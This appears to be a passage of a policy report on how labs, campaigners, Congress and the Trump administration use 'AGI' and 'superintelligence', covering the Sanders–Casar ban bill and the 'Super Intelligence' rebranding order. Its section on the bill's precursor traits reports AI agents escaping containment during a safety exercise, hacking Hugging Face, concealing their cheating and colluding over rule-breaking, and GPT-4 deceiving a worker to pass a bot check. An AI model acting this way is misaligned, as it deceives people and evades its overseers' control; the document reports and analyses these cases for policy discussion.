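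In the same letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might retreat from releasing its models openly. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without public weights. An open model is more personal in the sense that people can run and modify it on their own computers, whereas Meta decides what a closed assistant can do, even if it is closely tailored to its user.

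Microsoft's version came from its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whose *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) described AI that always works in the service of people, usually concentrates on one field, and has limited autonomy. His main example was medical diagnosis. A Microsoft system had solved 85% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors managed about 20% at most. He expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years. This would not be superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because a system that only diagnoses patients does not outperform people in practically every field.

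By calling its goal "humanist superintelligence", Microsoft presented autonomy as the danger. Suleyman asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter, and wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". But in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), published the same day, he said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement "and we should", even though he had questioned how anyone could contain such a system. He also proposed an AI companion for everyone, which would need to be general enough to help with schoolwork, errands and worries.

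Suleyman expected his team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. Seven months later, Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was already using its own. This suggests that Microsoft moved quickly, but doesn't show whether it gave up any capability to gain control.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg suggested the term AGI, has kept using it. The company's paper *Levels of AGI*, first released in November 2023, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale. It rated a system by how well it performs and, separately, by whether it is narrow or general.

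| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults | Image generators |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% | The Go program AlphaGo |
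| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To reach a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers placed ChatGPT at level 1. According to jasmi.news, they thought most people's idea of AGI corresponds to level 2. A general system at level 5 is superintelligence, which makes it the top of the scale rather than a separate goal.

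The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, because people can use a very capable system merely as a tool. Separate ratings help describe risk. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, could be rated superhuman, narrow and low in autonomy, and a regulator would learn more from those three ratings than from the label "humanist superintelligence". As with OpenAI's charter, though, someone still has to decide which tasks count.

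DeepMind has kept using the term AGI in its safety work. In April 2025 its researchers published an approach to the dangers of AGI that focused on level 4. In March 2026 the company proposed measuring progress toward AGI across ten mental abilities, including memory, attention and social cognition.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Amodei explained his objections to "AGI" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He found the term imprecise and thought it had picked up too much hype and science fiction. He also disliked hearing heads of AI companies talk about building it as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He used "powerful AI" instead, and gave it these properties:

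- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
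- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Dario Amodei summed up "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The term sounds modest, but it describes a far more extreme system than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and comes close to Bostrom's superintelligence.

Anthropic used the phrase "powerful AI" in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for the AI Action Plan. It expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and listed four of the properties Amodei had described, leaving out the millions of copies. It used this forecast to argue for government tests of models' security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories, and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027.

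The list of properties probably suited this purpose better than "AGI" would have. An official could see why a machine with a Nobel laureate's knowledge of biology might need testing without first deciding whether AGI was realistic. The plan, released in July, did include security evaluations of frontier models and stronger enforcement of export controls. But Anthropic was one of thousands of respondents, and both ideas were already familiar in Washington.

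Amodei used the phrase again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of such systems. Anthropic has not avoided the word "superintelligence" altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that the company has a team studying how to control a future superintelligence.

### Investment in superintelligence

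SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It still had no product or revenue in July 2026, when it announced a "substantial" investment from the chipmaker Nvidia. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

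The companies did not disclose the sum, but Globes put it at about $5 billion and said Nvidia would probably get the money back through sales of its processors. If so, the investment is weaker evidence of faith in superintelligence than its size suggests. Globes also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to make progress toward a product.

Meta could pay for much of its effort with advertising revenue. In June 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs, agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It also hired Gross away from SSI. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast $115–135 billion for that year.

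The new name cannot explain most of the rise in Meta's spending in 2025. In January, five months before the rebranding, Zuckerberg had already announced plans to spend $60–65 billion. After the rebranding, Meta still cut about 600 positions from the superintelligence division in October.

### Why the companies changed words

The dates fit poorly with the simplest explanation, that AGI seemed so close that companies needed a new goal, although Altman's January 2025 post supports it. OpenAI adopted "superintelligence" in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. Meta took up the word after its Llama models had stumbled, as Siegler pointed out in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, so it was hardly moving on from a goal it had reached. And when OpenAI's leaders did think AGI might have arrived, they went back to the word "AGI". Brockman called the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 the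 beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Asked whether the model could herald AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model."

Siegler attributes the change to the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which had made "AGI" a troublesome word. This explanation fits Microsoft best. Goldman and Kahn reported that the contract had barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team less than two weeks after the October 2025 agreement freed it from these restrictions. However, Suleyman was already talking about "humanist superintelligence" in July, while the ban was in force. Siegler suspected that the new word might let Microsoft work at the frontier before OpenAI declared AGI. But a contract that forbade AGI research would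 hardly have permitted work on something more capable, so Microsoft still needed the new agreement to do that work.

OpenAI's interest was different, because declaring AGI would have reduced Microsoft's rights under their contract. Talking about superintelligence may have let Altman sound ambitious without provoking Microsoft. By the time Brockman announced the AGI era, the AGI clause was gone. This explanation does not apply to SSI or Meta, which never had such a contract.

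The remaining explanation is that companies needed a larger promise to attract money and staff. Goldman and Kahn called the rebranding "better marketing than science". Forrester's *Meta* describes the company as reinventing itself for a second time, first from social media to the metaverse and now to superintelligence. Meta needed to persuade shareholders that its spending was worthwhile and researchers to leave OpenAI and SSI. Promising superintelligence suited both audiences better than promising to catch up with ChatGPT.

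SSI seems to be the strongest case for this explanation, since it had little to show investors except a goal and its founders. But Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025 without a product or "superintelligence" in its name. Investors were evidently willing to back a well-known founder from OpenAI. The word may account for some of the difference between that $12 billion valuation and SSI's $32 billion, but so may Sutskever's record as one of the most influential researchers in the field.

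## The campaign to ban superintelligence

In June 2025 Meta created a laboratory to build superintelligence. On 22 October campaigners asked governments to forbid anyone from building it, in the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence published by the Future of Life Institute. Two bills in the US Senate now define superintelligence, and one would make developing it a crime.

### Why campaigners preferred the word to AGI

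Earlier that year, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had argued that AGI is too vague a term for policy, while superintelligence names a distinct danger. It defined superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The paper did not call for a ban. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang would soon lead Meta's new laboratory.

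*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country with sole possession of a superintelligent system could speed up all its military research and perhaps gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. A country that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so the paper predicts that they would sabotage any project that came too close, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument depends on the system being far more capable than people. A system that only equalled an office worker could disrupt an economy, but it is less clear that it would let one country dominate the others.

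As a measurement, their definition is no better than most definitions of AGI. "Vastly" and "nearly all" are as open to dispute as the "most" in OpenAI's charter. In October 2025 Hendrycks and a larger group of co-authors even published a scored test for AGI, so the supposedly vaguer word now had the more detailed measure. Congress also found a use for AGI that year, in its instructions to the Pentagon's steering committee. (A bill summarised by BillTrack50 would have put AGI in the committee's name. The act that passed kept it only in the committee's duties.)

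The advantage of the term "superintelligence" is its high threshold. In 2025, people who disagreed about exactly where it lay could still agree that no chatbot had reached it, which was harder to do with AGI. But that agreement weakens as systems improve, and it does not help a government that wants to act early. A state deciding whether to sabotage a rival, or a regulator deciding whether to stop a training run, has to judge a system that does not exist yet, so it would have to look at chips, data centres and the pace of research.

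Campaigners had other reasons to like the word. They could quote companies that had announced superintelligence as their goal, and they could oppose it without opposing the AI that people already used. In the statement's introduction, they welcome AI tools that may bring health and prosperity, but object to plans for systems that outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### The statement and the 2023 letter

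The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. One signatory, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, counted more than 800 other prominent signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Members of the public could also sign, and the total later passed 100,000.

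In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute had organised a better-known letter with a much more specific demand.

| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs do not | Not specified |
| When | Immediately | Not specified |
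| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

The 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", had no agreed measure either, but each lab knew roughly which of its planned models it covered. No major lab paused. The 2025 statement called for a much longer halt, possibly a permanent one, but a company could have continued every training run then in progress by claiming that none would produce superintelligence.

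Dean Ball, a policy writer who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a different objection from Daniel Castro, a think-tank analyst, who said that supporters of a ban assume systems that do not exist, and may never exist, are about to arrive. Castro's point is weaker, because a ban on something dangerous is easier to enforce before anyone has it.

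The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, the signatories did not need to agree on where superintelligence begins. Someone would still have to decide which safety measures were adequate and how many scientists had to agree for there to be a consensus.

Other campaigners have tried to solve the problem of definition directly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft treaty limits how much computing power developers may use and presumes that any project exceeding the limits without an international agency's permission aims to create superintelligence. It also restricts "precursor steps", meaning earlier work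 that makes superintelligence substantially more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also from the institute, proposes an agreement with the same purpose.

An inspector under the draft treaty could count chips and operations without having to judge a machine's intelligence. That makes the rule enforceable, but the rule would also stop large projects that had no chance of producing superintelligence. The word "superintelligence" only explains the reason for the compute limit, which determines who must stop. Compute thresholds in a treaty would need regular revision, as those in California's law do.

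### A definition in the Senate

The word had reached the Senate before the campaigners' statement came out. On 29 September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of the following:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and toward broad goals.
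- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might escape human control.

The second condition fits the usual meaning of AGI, because it only requires a machine to match people. The other two add autonomy and a risk of losing control. A system no cleverer than a person could therefore count as superintelligence under the bill. The definition would also exclude a brilliant system that only answered questions.

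The bill's loose definition of superintelligence matters less than it might because, as with the Pentagon's AGI committee, no company's rights depend on it. Companies' duties depend on how much computation they use to train a system. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California had just adopted. It would fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day. The department would also study superintelligence, tell Congress how likely it was, and suggest ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

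### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first used the campaigners' text in a March 2026 bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes the demands of both the 2025 statement and the 2023 letter. This is good evidence that the 2025 statement reached a legislator, but Sanders also quoted the older letter, so he did not need the word "superintelligence" to argue for a halt.

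On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would only have to meet one. The first covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of tasks, which is close to the Hawley–Blumenthal wording but without the conditions about autonomy and self-modification. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

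The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If so, the sponsors had raised the threshold in less than three weeks. The wording of 3 September would have banned a system that only equals an experienced professional at office work, and the later wording might not. Both versions need to specify which humans the system is compared with. An average adult is a much lower standard than the best specialist in each field, and many existing models would beat the average adult at a long list of tasks.

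The definition based on disempowerment avoids comparison with people and comes closer to what campaigners fear. Under it, a narrow system that could disable every power grid might count as superintelligence. But nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower people, so officials would have to infer this ability from simulations or from smaller skills, such as hacking and deception.

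### The precursor list and current models

The bill also bans systems that have not reached superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, including inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names several of the six. Current models already come close to some and plainly have others:

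- *Automating or greatly accelerating AI research.* By August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*
- *Getting around restrictions to hack into computers.* OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face that summer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of them escaped containment during a safety exercise.
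- *Deceiving humans.* The same agents tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.
- *Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.* Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out significant help with biological weapons. Whether such a model qualifies may depend on whether the safeguards count.
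- *Modifying its own functions.* An agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions arguably does this. A stricter reading would require it to change its own weights, which most released models cannot do.

Deception is the easiest condition to satisfy. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a worker online that it had a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A bill that bans any system able to deceive people could therefore outlaw GPT-4, although the 2023 letter asked labs to pause training only on more powerful models.

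The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that even if every task were automated, people would still have to do the work between tasks that nobody can easily specify. Anthropic reported no work at its highest level of automation. On Narayanan's account, a model could do a quarter of a laboratory's research work without automating "the process", which is the bill's phrase. But the bill also covers a system that greatly accelerates research, so the developer would also have to show that its model does not do that.

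Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the models leading laboratories develop today. It quotes the sponsors' warning in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

When he unveiled the bill in September, two months before Reason's article, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare a program that reads X-rays, but it could still apply to general models with the listed traits. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and only superintelligence itself would be destroyed. A company might therefore be able to keep a model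 after removing the banned trait. Removing a model's ability to deceive people would be very difficult, though, because the model needs much the same skill to write a convincing villain or play poker.

The word "superintelligence" has its greatest legal effect in this clause. The six traits would apply whatever the category was called, but "could lead to" superintelligence is open-ended. Better memory or planning could also lead to it, so a company would struggle to know in advance whether an ordinary improvement was a crime.

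### The pause and the new department

A separate part of the bill pauses work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that this means systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. In the European Union, passing the same threshold only brings safety duties. A start-up that used 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have to stop work under this bill, though it would have no duties for that model under California's SB 53. GPT-4 probably passed the threshold too.

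The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This end point is easier to recognise than the arrival of AGI, but developers cannot control it. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

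The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor advanced systems at every stage and work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be forced to dissolve, a penalty known as the "corporate death penalty".

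Some people who worry about advanced AI think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill, saying a "more measured approach" was necessary. Several AI company employees supported it, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

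### Which risks reached Congress

Warnings of extinction and loss of control accompanied the word "superintelligence". Sanders asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control" and called AI an existential threat. He compared a possible disaster to Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

Senators had heard warnings about these dangers before but had not always taken them literally. At a hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal read out an old warning by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Two years later, Blumenthal co-sponsored a bill that would require officials to study existential threats. The word "superintelligence" alone cannot explain this change, because other things had happened in between, including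 the statement on extinction risk and large improvements in AI models.

Sanders and Casar added risks that do not depend on a machine smarter than people. Sanders said AI could endanger democratic institutions and the global financial system, and his data centre bill also cites warnings about lost jobs. His account of AI continues his long campaign against the power of the very rich. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, gives the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". That complaint is about both the power of the oligarchs and the loss of human control, and a company that kept perfect control of its machines would resolve the second problem but worsen the first.

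These additions were a smaller change than they appear. The introduction to the 2025 statement had already listed economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and civil liberties alongside extinction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, mentions civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" in its opening. Campaigners had kept the statement's demand narrow and its list of reasons long so that Bannon and a progressive senator could each find a reason to support it.

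Events probably did more than vocabulary to prompt the bill. Sanders's announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, and several heads of AI companies were asking for more government oversight. A bill against "uncontrollable AI" could have drawn on the same events, but a permanent ban would have been harder to justify on the grounds that people cannot control a system, because engineers might learn to control it. Supporters can use the word "superintelligence" to argue that some machines should never exist, which goes further than the 2025 statement.

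### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no later action. The Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposed new oversight, and that same week he told the United Nations that he would call all AI "superintelligence". Unless Congress passes them first, both bills will lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027.

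In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He said a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Narayanan also considers a closed loop of self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence. He thinks people can stay in control while they still take part in the overall process, but that full self-improvement could end that control. Casar would still have to define recursive self-improvement. The current bill mentions it once without defining it, and he pointed to that bill when an interviewer asked how a ban would work.

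## The US order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Six days earlier, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of machine. The order gave all AI almost the same name, but it did not change which technologies federal law covers or what companies have to do.

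### From a complaint to an order

At the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and wanted a new name for AI, because the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, took this for an offhand remark at the time. But in December 2025 Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order that directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws.

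On 19 September 2026, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to vote on a new name for AI. The options included "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". He posted several polls that month, and "superior intelligence" won at least one, according to Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*.

Trump announced a different choice, "super", to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He said "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that "all United States documents and hopefully the world's" would use "super" instead. He seemed unsure whether anyone would adopt it, saying, "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do, and maybe I don't."

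Officials began using the term "Super Intelligence" before any formal order. A State Department official told American diplomats to substitute it for every reference to artificial intelligence in their documents and positions. The next day, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the term at the UN Security Council.

Another Truth Social vote offered only "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which places the vote after the UN speech. If that timing is right, the vote could not have decided the name, because Trump had already announced it. The vote was also a poor guide to public opinion, since the voters were people who followed Trump and chose to take part.

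### What the order requires

Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), argues that the term "artificial intelligence" is out of date. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order claims that new technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human thinking.

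These reasons concern the most capable systems, but the new name applies to all AI systems. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use "Super Intelligence" to the "maximum extent permitted by law" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. Wherever the rule applies, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

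Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and presidential orders keep their wording. Trump's June 2026 order on testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models therefore still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

| Text | Name it uses after the order |
|---|---|
| New press release from a federal agency | Super Intelligence |
| New federal policy paper | Super Intelligence |
| Federal research grant awarded in August 2026 | Artificial intelligence, unless the agency amends it |
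| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act | Artificial intelligence, unless Congress amends it |
| State law or state agency's website | Whatever the state chooses |

The order defines Super Intelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, so the two terms cover the same systems. That section is part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The definition covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump had used the same definition for "AI" in his January 2025 order on American AI dominance, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025).

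This arrangement was supposed to be temporary. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have been made public by early December, although Kratsios may have delivered one privately.

Wiley expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's Security Council speech. In it, he discussed economic growth and scientific discovery, warned against new international bodies that might constrain innovation, and described American work on testing models and preventing cyberattacks. These policy aims give little indication of what a legal definition would cover.

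The boundary could affect what federal AI programmes cover. If Congress only replaced one name with the other, every programme would cover the same systems as before. A definition limited to the most capable models would fit the order's stated reasons better. But if it replaced the current definition of AI throughout federal law, research programmes and standards work might no longer fully cover ordinary machine learning. Congress could avoid that by keeping both terms, but agencies would then need the term "artificial intelligence" again for everything below the new threshold.

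### Spam filters and superintelligence

The executive branch has called AI "Super Intelligence" since September, and the statutory definition of AI covers even a spam filter. A spam filter predicts whether a message is junk and decides which folder to put it in. People set its objective, and its decisions affect what they see in their inboxes.

Walker pointed out that "superintelligence" already meant AI that surpasses people, and she could not determine whether Trump meant it that way. The White House did not immediately answer her question.

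In the older sense of the word, the sentence "superintelligence should be banned until it is safe" calls for a ban on companies building machines much more capable than people. It would not affect existing chatbots, medical software or spam filters. Companies could not show that such a machine was safe by testing it, because building it would be illegal. They would have to rely on research into how to control it, and the ban could last for decades or never end.

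If the word is used in the order's sense of "Super Intelligence", the same sentence calls for a ban on nearly all software that makes predictions. Banks would have to switch off their fraud detection, and email providers their spam filters. "Until it is safe" would also mean something different, because regulators could examine each product separately. They might approve a spam filter quickly but take years to decide on a chatbot. The sentence would amount to a proposal for licensing existing products, which many supporters of a ban on superintelligence would reject. Politicians could also use this reading to ridicule the ban as an attempt to outlaw spam filters.

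The order's definition also makes Trump's own statements ambiguous. He told the UN, "we will only encourage super intelligence". Under the order's definition, that is an ordinary promise to support the technology industry, but in the older sense it is a promise to encourage the kind of machine that Vernor Vinge thought would end human control. Trump has also said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. That is hard to believe of a market that includes spam filters, where many companies can do well at once. It makes more sense as a claim about a single decisive machine, so Trump may sometimes use the term in something close to its older sense.

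The government writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalised words, while researchers and companies usually write "superintelligence" as one. Listeners cannot hear the difference, and even careful readers can miss it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek report on the order, spells Trump's term as one word in its headline.

Meta's leaders now use both meanings. Mark Zuckerberg used the president's term on an earnings call in October. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". An investor who had heard only the call might not realise that Wang was warning about something Meta had not yet built.

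The order does not change any existing law. An executive order cannot amend a statute, and the California and New York laws on frontier models use their own definitions. The bills in Congress also use their own definitions, so calling spam filters "Super Intelligence" would not bring them under the proposed ban on "artificial superintelligence" described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

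If Congress used "superintelligence" in a law on catastrophic risk without defining it, though, a company could argue that the word's ordinary meaning had changed, because federal documents had for years used nearly the same term for all AI. The company would probably lose, because the context would make the law's purpose clear, but the drafters could prevent the dispute by defining the word.

For companies, the more likely problem is paperwork. Wiley warned that federal language might diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules, and expected "SI" to spread to guidance and requests for bids. Suppose an agency asks bidders to describe how they manage the risks of SI. A supplier could answer with its existing AI policy, but its lawyers would have to confirm that the agency meant only AI. If the contract used "SI" without defining it, the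 supplier might later find that its promise covered a machine smarter than humans, which does not exist.

### Federal agencies

In October, the State Department issued more detailed instructions in an internal cable, which extended the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, announced that it was updating its communications.

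Giella found that officials had mostly complied by 6 December, though "AI" was still easy to find. The State Department's web page for Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the supply chain for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their titles or descriptions. One was called "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization".

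Habit explains this better than defiance. Scientists publish under their projects' names, so renaming MAESTRO would make the project harder to find. An official who wanted to resist the order would also be unlikely to put "Super Intelligence" at the top of the page.

Some officials have been more careful. On 13 November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, then said he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin might have been half joking.

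In late October Trump pledged to go further and remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) found it unclear whether he meant documents outside the federal government, which his order gives him no power over.

The new name also appears in the titles of two separate federal bodies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued guidance on corporate compliance. The names are so similar that Newsweek attributed this guidance to Clayton's group. The mistake matters to companies that want to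 know what prosecutors expect, because the guidance is the Justice Department's.

Trump was already calling for an "AI Force" on 19 September, three days before he announced the new name at the UN, so the renaming did not bring about Clayton's group.

### California, Congress and the companies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 30 September requiring California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Federal and state offices in California must therefore use different names for the same software. Newsom's order keeps the state's documents consistent with its laws, which refer to artificial intelligence.

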